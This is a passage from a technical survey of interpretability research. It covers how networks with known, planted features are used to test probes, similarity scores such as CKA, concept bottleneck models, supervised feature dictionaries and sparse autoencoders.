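A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer about as much as replacing the whole input, while a value near 0 means that the swap barely changes the layer.

A layer that held only the class label would also have a sensitivity of 0, because swapping synonyms never changes the class. The informative results therefore come from the earlier layers. In trained convolutional networks, the second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, but insensitivity to swaps one level up began only at the third layer, and so on. A network that replaces each group of symbols with its hidden parent, one level at a time, would show this pattern.

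Deep networks learned the task from about n·m^L examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms per symbol and L the number of levels. With three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms per symbol and expansions of two symbols, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks' sensitivity to synonyms fell at the same training size as their error on new inputs. This is good evidence that the hidden symbols are involved in solving the task, though Cagnetta and colleagues did not replace internal activations to test whether the output depends on the networks' representations of those symbols.

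Their explanation is that a learner can group synonyms by comparing how often they occur in each class. With random rules, a low-level group such as ab occurs a little more often in some classes than in others, and its synonym cc occurs with the same frequencies because both stand for P. The learner needs enough examples to tell these differences from sampling noise. If v is the number of symbols per level, the relative size of the differences is about √(mv/m^L), and that of the noise with N examples is about √(nmv/N). The two are equal when N = n·m^L, the number of examples that the networks needed.

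The recovery fails when any of several conditions is missing. Networks with only one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, as did deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where they do not learn features. The most important condition is that some low-level groups are more common in some classes than in others. When Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task in which every group is equally common in all classes, even deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. XOR is the simplest example of such a task, since neither feature alone helps predict the label.

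### Extracting concepts from dSprites networks

A more familiar test is to look for named factors in networks trained on images. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained one convolutional network to classify dSprites images by shape and another to classify them by the combination of shape and size. Neither network received separate labels for the factors. Both reached 100% accuracy on held-out images.

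Their method, CME, first fits a predictor for each factor at each layer, using 100 images with known factor values and many without, and keeps the best layer for each factor. It then fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, that predicts the network's output from the predicted factors. If the combined model agrees with the network on new images, the network's behaviour can at least be described in terms of those factors.

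CME predicted the factors relevant to each task accurately and the irrelevant ones poorly. The two-step model agreed with the shape network on 100% of held-out images and with the shape-and-size network on 99.3%. An older method, Net2Vec, scored 24.5% and 38.3%. Always naming the same shape would score 33% on the shape task, which is higher than Net2Vec's 24.5%, so Net2Vec may not have been a fair comparison.

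The results are weaker evidence about label-only learning than they seem. The second network chooses among 18 labels, one for each pairing of three shapes and six sizes. Each label determines both shape and size, so predicting them from the label alone gives 100% accuracy. A network whose last layer encoded only 18 unrelated labels would therefore pass the test. The test shows that CME can find information known to be in the network, but not that the network represents shape and size separately. A yes-or-no label such as "heart AND left half" would be a harder test.

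The low scores on irrelevant factors are also hard to interpret. Position had 16 possible values along each axis in the reduced dataset, so 100 labelled images provided only about six examples of each. The comparison did not include an untrained network, which would have shown how much the shortage of labels mattered.

Kazhdan and colleagues also applied CME to a network trained to name bird species in photographs, and agreement fell to about 74%. They concluded that the network was relying on information outside the 112 annotated concepts. They may be right, but for this task nobody knew which concepts the label required, so we can't tell whether the drop reflects a limitation of the network or of the method.

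### How much a label can teach

Song and colleagues argue that labels limit what a network can learn about features, however many examples it receives. They define the signal for a new feature as the information it adds about the label once the network has the earlier features:

signal(f_k) = I(Y; f_k | f_1, …, f_(k−1)).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. The label's entropy, H(Y), is the average number of bits needed to specify the label. The signals of all the features add up to at most H(Y), so at least one of k features has a signal of H(Y)/k or less. For example, a balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit, so with ten features, at least one has a signal of 0.1 bits or less.

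For the AND task, f1 alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the label, and f2 then adds 0.5, for the label's full entropy of 0.81 bits. For XOR, whichever feature comes first provides nothing and the second provides 1 bit. This fits the difficulty of learning XOR, because when a network has neither feature, learning only one doesn't help it predict the label. Similarly, with Hermann and Lampinen's redundant pairs, once a network can determine the label from colour, there is no signal for learning shape.

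Song and colleagues tested the idea with their paired digits. They replaced the left digit with noise in some images and made the right digit match the left one in some proportion of cases. They trained the network on the left digit's label, then measured how well its features could be used to identify the right digit. The features for the right digit got worse as the left digit became more reliable, even though the right digit's relation to the label had not changed. Across all the settings, the calculated signal and the measured accuracy had a correlation of 0.92.

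The inequality is sound, but it limits information about the label, and a network may need to represent much more than that to compute the label. In the version of the Random Hierarchy Model with eight classes, a label carries 3 bits. The four hidden symbols just above the input together carry 12 bits, and the networks still learned to recognise them. Each example's label supplied at most 3 bits, but the networks trained on thousands of examples generated by the same rules.

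Inferring a limit on learning from the inequality assumes that a feature's signal determines how easily a network learns it. This is plausible when several features can each predict the same label directly, as the two digits did, but less so when the features are stages in a computation, because the network may need all of them to get the answer.

### When training favours components over shortcuts

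A network is more likely to learn the intended components when each is informative about the label by itself and no easier feature predicts the label nearly as well. Two experiments from 2026 show that changing the amount of training data can also reverse the outcome.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) repeated the test of easy against hard features with larger datasets. Each feature was a parity, meaning it depended on whether an odd or even number of bits in a hidden subset were on (XOR is the two-bit case). One feature used 8 bits and matched the label 85% of the time, while the other used 6 to 12 bits and matched it between 50% and 100% of the time. Both transformers and MLPs (plain networks of fully connected layers) learned to use the more accurate feature in every setting once they had at least 80,000 examples. The 2020 result, which came from 256 examples, therefore seems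 partly due to a shortage of data.

More data did not always solve the problem. Paren also combined one perfect feature with five easy ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the MLPs and transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to learn the perfect feature when it was a parity hidden among 10 or more bits. Both had learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples when no other feature was present. Unlimited new examples helped the MLPs, but the transformers often did worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

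Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a network should switch. Suppose that using a feature costs L bits to describe the rule, plus c bits per example to correct the rule's errors. With N training examples the total is L + N·c. A hard feature that predicts better has a larger L and a smaller c, so it becomes the cheaper choice when

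N > (L_hard − L_easy) / (c_easy − c_hard).

As a rough example using Hermann and Lampinen's numbers, a feature that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47. Over 256 examples, the more accurate feature saves about 65 bits. On this account, a network should adopt the XOR feature only if learning it takes fewer than 65 extra bits compared with the easy one.

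Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of coloured digits, training networks to classify each digit as less than or greater than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. They estimated L for each feature from how quickly a network learned it when the other features were shuffled. The formula's predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which trained networks changed the feature they relied on most, although the actual changes were gradual. The researchers measured reliance by shuffling features in the input and recording the drop in accuracy, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the networks' activations.

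The training method can also matter. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to a task where each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph and ordinary networks use only the digit. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent meant to make later rounds learn something new. Probes recovered the content of the photograph much better from late rounds than from early ones. But in a separate test on data unlike the training set, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining ordinary ones.

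More training data can remove one shortcut but introduce another. In a second version of the coloured-digit task, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. As the training set grew, the networks first relied more on the digit's shape, then less as they switched to the watermarks.

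## Trained reference networks checked against planted features

Researchers can use planted features to test component-trained networks before relying on them as references. They train several networks on chosen features, so they know which features each one computes, and then check whether networks that compute the same features get the highest similarity scores.

Often they don't, mainly because a network can compute two features equally well while its activations vary far more with one than with the other.

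### Variance explained

Suppose a network for the AND task stores f1 in one unit as 0 or 3, and f2 in another as 0 or 1. It divides the first unit by 3, adds the second, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5. It labels every drawing correctly and needs both features to do so. If each feature is 1 half the time, the first unit has a variance of 9/4 and the second 1/4, so f1 accounts for 90% of the layer's variance and f2 for 10%.

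Lampinen and colleagues call this share the variance explained by a feature. They fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does, and calculate

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(x) − W·f(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²).

Here φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for input x, f(x) is the feature's value (both shifted to average zero), and W holds the fitted weights. R² measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature predicts. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activations, and in the example it would score 100% for both features.

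Their main experiment used a four-layer MLP with 32-bit inputs. One output had to equal a single input bit (the easy feature), and another had to equal the parity of four other bits (the hard feature). The remaining 27 bits were noise. The network computed both features perfectly on held-out inputs, and both had the same role at the last hidden layer, each determining one output. As mentioned earlier, the easy feature explained more than half the variance in this network and the hard one about 5%.

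Longer training did not equalize the variance explained by the easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, and it grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

A researcher who looked at this network without knowing its task could easily miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. When they kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. They had to keep at least four directions to get above chance on the hard feature.

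The hard feature's trace affected the network's answers despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature on and with it off, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input, and changed its answers for the other feature only when the edit was extremely large. The hard feature needed smaller edits than the easy one, as one would expect if its two values lie closer together.

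### Where the imbalance comes from

Networks usually learn easy features first, so the imbalance could be an effect of learning order. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks on one feature until they mastered it, then adding the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since the networks would have learned it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

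Another part of the explanation is that a hard feature can be computed in several ways. A network that computes parity may hold intermediate results, such as "the first two bits are both on", which vary with the four relevant bits without matching the parity itself. To include this variance, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits its own indicator and predicted the activations from all 16, since any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these indicators. Even with this variance included, a large gap remained when the network had learned both features together. The gap disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

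The training schedule is part of what defines a trained reference network. Two networks trained on the same two features, both with perfect accuracy, can have quite different activations because one was trained on the hard feature first.

Other incidental choices also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. A feature that was on in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one that was on in 50%. Transformers that output several features in sequence generally represented the earlier ones more strongly. In a test with English sentences, features with many possible values explained more variance near the output than yes-or-no features did.

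The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature, so researchers can't simply correct for difficulty. Among networks trained to report the colour, shape and texture of an object, plain convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, whose layers also pass their input directly to later layers, favoured shape, although they also learned colour first and shape last. MLPs trained with dropout (randomly switching units off during training) and the common optimiser Adam had a slight bias towards hard features. The tendency to favour easy features is fairly general, but the size and sometimes the direction of the bias depend on details that a researcher might not think to report.

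The imbalance can also affect classifiers trained on a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had already learned both features and trained classifiers on their activations to predict a new label, which depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. When both features were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A component-trained network is therefore not a neutral starting point for studying which features a classifier uses to predict a label.

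### What similarity scores respond to

The formula for linear CKA, the similarity measure introduced earlier, becomes simpler when the features are independent and each has its own direction at right angles to the others. If feature i explains a share pᵢ of the variance in one network and qᵢ in the other, and the features account for all the variance, then

CKA = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√(Σ pᵢ²) · √(Σ qᵢ²)).

Only the variance shares matter. The reference is the two-unit network above, with f1 as the easy feature, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares it with three other networks. The figures were calculated for illustration, not measured.

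| Compared network | Share of f1 | Share of f2 | CKA with the reference | Could compute f1 AND f2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only f1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | no |
| Holds both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | yes |
| Holds only f2 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | no |

The network that has discarded f2 looks almost identical to the reference, while one that holds the same two features as the reference looks noticeably different. A network that holds both features scores lower than the one without f2 whenever f2's share is above about 18%.

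Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each network, they measured how different its activations were for every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences between networks. On their 32-bit inputs, a network trained to output both the easy feature and the XOR feature closely resembled one trained on a label that the easy feature predicted perfectly. A comparison using CKA gave a similar pattern.

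In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared the two-feature network with networks trained on only one of the features. The two-feature network looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. If it were used as the reference, a label-only network would score high if it had learned only the easy feature and low if it had learned only the hard one.

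The hard-only networks did not resemble one another much either. The two small XOR networks described earlier, which reach the same answers through different hidden units, help to explain why. If all four inputs are equally common, the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.20, while each has a CKA of 0.63 with a layer that only copies f1 and f2 and does none of the XOR computation. Hermann and Lampinen applied RSA to the same pair and got a negative correlation. They suspect that large trained networks contain units of both kinds, which would explain why the similarity between such networks is still above zero.

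Lampinen and colleagues made a comparison like the one with a copied input, but between many MLPs, each trained to output two features. Two networks that computed parities could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

Like a probe, a similarity score needs a baseline. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name the shape, texture or colour of objects in the Trifeature images, then compared the networks using RSA. The average similarity was 0.62 between pairs of networks trained on shape, 0.41 between pairs trained on texture, and 0.62 between pairs of untrained networks. A score of 0.41 would therefore be as high as one could expect for texture, but rather low for shape.

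Networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. A plausible reason is that an untrained network carries some information about every feature, whereas training on a task strengthens one feature and weakens the rest. A label-only network that resembles an untrained network more than it resembles the reference may still have learned something, because training may have changed the reference in a different way.

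The similarity between two training runs of the reference can be a misleading ceiling for a score, though it is the obvious choice. In the 2025 comparisons, networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard ones better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. So a label-only network could exceed the ceiling without computing any of the reference's features.

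### Whether better scores or causal tests would help

Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues got much the same results when they compared MLPs using cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that rescaling the activations so that every direction counts equally would introduce another large bias. Their network has two yes-or-no outputs, so at most two directions in the last hidden layer can affect its answers. Equal weighting would let the other directions, which are irrelevant to its behaviour, dominate the score.

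Causal tests give stronger evidence about the features they test. But researchers generally use tools such as regression, clustering or a search for high-variance directions to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making the first look like the only mechanism.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour and looking for the parts responsible for each piece of it. This works well for their own network, because a researcher who had found only the easy feature would notice that it could not change the second output. The approach is harder to apply to a label-only network, which has just one output. If the label is "heart AND left half", only a test that moved a heart from one side to the other would reveal that the researcher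 had missed the position feature.

Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, shows how little a system's activations could in principle reveal about its computation. A system that worked this way would use its features at every step, but no straightforward probe would find them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats. The example therefore refutes any general guarantee that activations reveal computation, but it is little evidence of how ordinary networks are likely to store information.

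When the features are planted, a researcher can often probe for each one instead of relying on a single overall score. In the illustrative table, probes would recover both features perfectly from the reference and from the network with equal shares. From the network that holds only f1, they would recover f1 perfectly and f2 at chance. This comparison gives the right answer where CKA gave the wrong one, but it requires knowing the value of f2 for every input.

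### Concepts that carry extra information

Some component-trained networks have a fixed place for each feature. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts a set of named features, called concepts, and the second part predicts the label from those predictions alone. Training uses the correct values of both the concepts and the label. A researcher might expect such a network to be an excellent reference, because each concept's unit is supposed to represent that concept.

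A unit can predict its own concept perfectly and still carry information about other concepts, which is called leakage. For example, the unit for "square" could output 0.95 for a square on the left and 0.99 for a square on the right. Rounding the output to 0 or 1 gives the correct shape every time, but the exact value also reveals the position, and the second part of the network can use that information.

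Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, trace the problem to two papers from 2021. They credit Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that learned concepts tend to hold more information than intended, and Margeloiu and colleagues with showing that learned concepts may not capture the intended meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues tested informally for leakage by trying to predict one concept from the unit for another, independent concept. If nothing has leaked, the prediction should be no better than chance.

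That test stops working when the concepts are correlated, because even a clean unit then partly predicts the concepts correlated with its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore measure how well the true concepts predict one another, and count only departures from that baseline.

Their measure of prediction is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For k concepts, they fill a k × k table in which the entry in row i and column j is the AUC for predicting concept j from the unit for concept i. They fill a second table in the same way, using the true value of concept i instead of the unit. The oracle impurity score is

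OIS = (2/k) · ‖table from units − table from true values‖,

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 when the tables match and can be at most 1.

With two independent concepts, the table from true values has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If the "square" unit also reveals the position perfectly, one entry rises from 0.5 to 1 and the score is 0.5. If the position unit reveals the shape perfectly as well, the score is 0.71. For the balanced "heart AND left half" data described earlier, the true value of "heart" predicts "left" with an AUC of 0.69. A "heart" unit that predicts "left" equally well isn't leaking, and rightly wouldn't raise the score.

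To test the score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues planted a leak. They generated 3,000 sets of five correlated yes-or-no concepts and wrote two versions of the units. In the clean version, a unit was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was true, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. In the leaky version, they divided each of those ranges into 16 slots and used the slot to encode the other four concepts.

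The oracle impurity score was 5% for the clean units and 23% for the leaky ones. Three of the four standard disentanglement scores tested showed no significant difference, and the fourth changed by half a percentage point. This is a good demonstration that the new score detects something the old ones miss. But the leaky units determine every concept completely, so a classifier that decoded them perfectly would have given a score of about 75%. The small networks used as classifiers evidently decoded only part of the information. A leak that is hard to decode can therefore produce a low score.

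Leakage also affected trained models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on a task built from dSprites, one with concept units limited to values between 0 and 1 and one with unrestricted units. The two had similar concept and label accuracy. When the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts by setting their units to values that matched the truth, label accuracy rose in the restricted model and dropped significantly in the unrestricted one, which had much higher impurity scores. If the second part of a network relies on extra information in a unit, overwriting the unit destroys that information, even when the new value is right.

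Because the two models needed slightly different correction methods, the researchers repeated the test on two unrestricted models that differed only in the size of their label predictors. The model with the smaller predictor had higher impurity scores, and its performance got worse when they corrected its concepts.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the training images a background colour that matched the class 75% of the time. On the original images, the resulting model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the label poorly, even though the concepts fully determine it. The model also had higher impurity scores than one trained without the colours. They suggest that the concept units had absorbed the background colour, which is the most natural explanation. Concept accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

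Training on concept labels did not reliably prevent leakage. Bottleneck models with restricted units were the purest of the methods compared, but concept whitening, which also trains on concept labels, produced units at least as impure as those of some methods trained without them. A second score measures information spread over several units by testing how well a concept can be predicted from the units that don't correlate with it. Bottleneck models did best on that score too.

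Researchers could calculate these scores before using a bottleneck model as a reference. If the "square" unit also carries position, a label-only network might match that unit because it has learned position. However, the check requires the true value of every concept and covers only the listed concepts, so a unit that leaked an independent, unrecorded property would still get a perfect score.

### Supervised dictionaries for language models

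For most networks that people want to understand, nobody has recorded the factors that generated the training data, and there may be no sensible list of them. Supervised references can still be useful for these networks, because a researcher can choose attributes for a narrow family of inputs and look for those attributes inside an existing network.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the menu to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Each sentence has three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which name comes first. Earlier research had identified which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) are involved.

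They then built a supervised feature dictionary, with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for value v of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

u(v) = average of a over sentences with value v − average of a over all sentences.

A sentence's activation should then be roughly the overall average plus its three vectors. To change one attribute from v to v′, the researcher subtracts u(v) and adds u(v′).

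Editing can succeed even when a feature has no direction of its own. In the shared-unit network from the AND task, a single unit stores f1 + 2·f2. The vectors for f1 = 1 and f1 = 0 are +½ and −½, so turning a square into a circle means subtracting 1, which gives the correct value whether the shape is on the left or the right. The edit works because the researcher knows what f1 was beforehand.

The method fails when attributes don't combine by addition. If a unit holds f1 XOR f2, its average is ½ whichever value f1 takes, so both vectors for f1 are zero and the edit does nothing. Labelling Othello discs by colour would probably cause the same failure, whereas labelling them "mine" and "yours" would work. Makelov and colleagues also found that the choice of attributes is crucial, and they proved that, with unlimited data, the vectors shrink to zero for any attribute that can't be detected linearly.

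They validated the dictionary by using it to edit activations. For comparison, they replaced the activation with the one from a sentence that had the new value, and recorded the model's prediction. They then made the same change using only the dictionary, and the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. The test was less informative for the repeated name, because the model's prediction often agreed with the comparison prediction even when they changed nothing. They also replaced whole activations with the sums of their dictionary vectors, and the model still did the task well.

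This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows what the model does when the proposed features change. It also makes the dictionary a useful standard for SAEs, which must find features without being told the attributes. A supervised edit swaps one vector for another. Edits using SAEs trained on the task sentences had to change more features and were less successful. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to change 32 or more features before the effect was noticeable.

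The supervised dictionary also exposed a variance bias in SAEs trained on a real language model. In one attention head, both names affected the output, but the vectors for the name that occurs once were slightly longer. SAEs consistently found clear features for individual names when they occurred once but few when they were repeated, a gap that would have gone unnoticed without the supervised dictionary. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. Lampinen and colleagues had suspected a bias of this kind, because SAEs minimise squared error and high-variance features contribute most to that error.

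Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a quite different set of attributes might fit the model equally well, and that they studied only one task in one model. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) have since reduced the second limitation in *SAGE* by removing the need to know the circuit in advance. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and use gradients to estimate how much the model's output would change if a connection between two heads carried the other prompt's information. They then build the dictionary at the heads with the largest estimated effect.

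On the task with the two names, edits made with their dictionary for GPT-2 Small succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B on a second task, in which the model has to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Edits succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three, changing 16 SAE features produced the intended result 40% to 50% of the time on one group of edits.

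These success rates apply to places that Venhoff and colleagues selected because changing them had a large effect. They discarded groups of connections whose effect was less than 60% of the average. High scores at the remaining places show that the chosen attributes are stored there in a form that can be edited. But the dictionary has no entry for any other place where the model stores an attribute if the gradient estimate missed it, or for any attribute the model uses that nobody listed.

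## Synthetic activations with a planted dictionary of features

Researchers who generate activations, instead of recording them from a network, know every feature in the data because they planted each one, whereas a supervised dictionary covers only the attributes someone thought to list. Researchers use these synthetic activations mainly to test SAEs.

### Generating the activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They began by drawing 3,200 random directions of length 1, which form the planted dictionary. For each sample, they switched each feature on with a probability of 0.00625, independently of the rest, so that 20 features were on in an average sample. They gave each active feature a random positive strength, multiplied its direction by that strength, and added up the results:

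h = Σ bᵢ·cᵢ·dᵢ.

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off, cᵢ is the feature's strength, and dᵢ is its direction. The SAE receives only the sums h and has to recover the directions from them.

The method comes from older work on dictionary learning, but interpretability researchers mostly know it through *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, reports that these networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions when most feature values were zero.

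A network can store two features, f1 and f2, in one dimension as h = f1 − f2 if both are never negative and rarely active. Replacing negative values of h with 0 recovers f1, and doing the same to −h recovers f2, with errors only when both features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that the share of variance this decoder fails to explain approaches zero as the features become rarer, while a linear decoder always leaves at least half unexplained.

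Elhage and colleagues planted features in the inputs and let training determine their directions, as researchers also do when they compress a compiled transformer. A toy network can therefore show when training leads to superposition. Korznikov and colleagues chose the directions themselves, so their planted activations have superposition from the start, and the experiment tests whether a method can undo it.

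### Scoring the recovered features

An entry in an SAE's dictionary is called a latent. Each latent has a direction and fires on only some samples, so researchers can compare both its direction and the samples it fires on with those of the planted features.

The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, w·d / (‖w‖·‖d‖), where w is the latent's direction and d is the feature's. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues measured the similarity between each feature and its nearest latent, and counted recovered features using a threshold of 0.8. Under this rule, one latent can count for several features. The Hungarian algorithm avoids that by pairing each latent with a different feature to maximize the total similarity.

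For example, suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 to feature 1 and 0.8 to feature 2, while latent B has 0.7 and 0.1. Latent A is nearest to both features, which gives an average similarity of 0.85. The best one-to-one matching pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, for an average of 0.75.

Even a useless dictionary scores above zero on both measures. For example, if a dictionary consists of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.34 to it.

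To evaluate when a latent fires, researchers treat it as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is on, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them as 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy would be misleading here, as it was for the unbalanced dSprites labels, because a latent that never fired would score 99.4% on a feature that is on in 0.6% of samples.

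### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Computing it does not require knowing the true features, so it is the easiest score to report for a real network, but it can be perfect even when the SAE's dictionary is wrong.

In the earlier arrangement, features a, b and c have directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane. Every sample has either one or two features on, each with strength 1, and the six cases are equally common. Two unit vectors 120 degrees apart add up to a unit vector halfway between them, so the samples lie at the corners of a regular hexagon. Suppose an SAE instead learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

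| Features on | Angle of the sample | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0° | 60° and 300° |
| a and b | 60° | 60° |
| b | 120° | 60° and 180° |
| b and c | 180° | 180° |
| c | 240° | 180° and 300° |
| a and c | 300° | 300° |

The SAE reconstructs every sample exactly. It has the right number of latents, and on average 1.5 of them fire per sample, the same as the average number of features that are on. But each latent has a similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest feature and an F1 score of 2/3, which a latent that fired on every sample would also get. Two latents fire when a single feature is on, and only one fires when a pair of features is on.

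No method could have identified the planted dictionary from these samples, because both dictionaries generate the same six points equally often. But if 90% of samples had only one feature on, the planted directions would need an average of 1.1 active entries per sample and the wrong ones 1.9, so a method that selected the sparsest description would choose the planted directions.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

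Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. They compared four types:

- TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on every sample.
- BatchTopK keeps 20 per sample on average over a batch.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activations from nested subsets of their latents.

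When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

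In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%.

Those low percentages weight every feature equally, however rare it is. The planted probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If they had recovered exactly the most common 8%, those features would account for about 55% of all the times a feature was active. On the same assumption, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. An SAE can miss most of the dictionary and still represent most of what is active in a typical sample, though it would be of little use to someone looking for a rare feature.

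TopK's advantage also seems to depend on the setting. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 on at a time. TopK's average matched similarity was 0.98 with 3,072 equally common features. With 9,216 it fell to 0.23, while a plain SAE with a sparsity penalty reached 0.78. With 12,288 features TopK scored 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.14 that random directions would score.

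### Correlated and nested features

Features in these experiments switch on independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses features whose activations depend on one another. Its generator plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 on at a time.

To correlate the features, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers. It switches a feature on when its number exceeds a threshold, set so that a feature with probability p is on in a fraction p of samples. This lets features occur together more or less often than chance without changing how common each one is.

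The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be on only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent are never on together. Requiring the parent to be on would make children too rare without a correction. Suppose a parent is on in 10% of samples and its child should be on in 2%. If the generator drew the child with a probability of 0.02 and then required the parent, the child would be on in only 0.2% of samples. The generator therefore draws the child with a probability of 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, then adjusts further for the child's siblings.

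Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the unknown number of features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88, even though they explained comparatively little variance. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same activations with the true labels averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these features, and it was easy to extract with the true labels.

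Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the highest explained variance but poor directions and poor F1 scores. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains unexplained. To find out why they recovered so little, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. The planted directions overlap more in a smaller space. There, the other SAEs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more but recovered the planted features less well. They were evidently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve their reconstructions.

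The choice of generator may have favored Matryoshka SAEs, since they build general latents before specific ones and the planted features include a hierarchy. They still led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the hierarchy. But Shi and colleagues report no difference between Matryoshka and other SAEs in tests on board-game models, where the features are also known.

### Testing the scores used on language models

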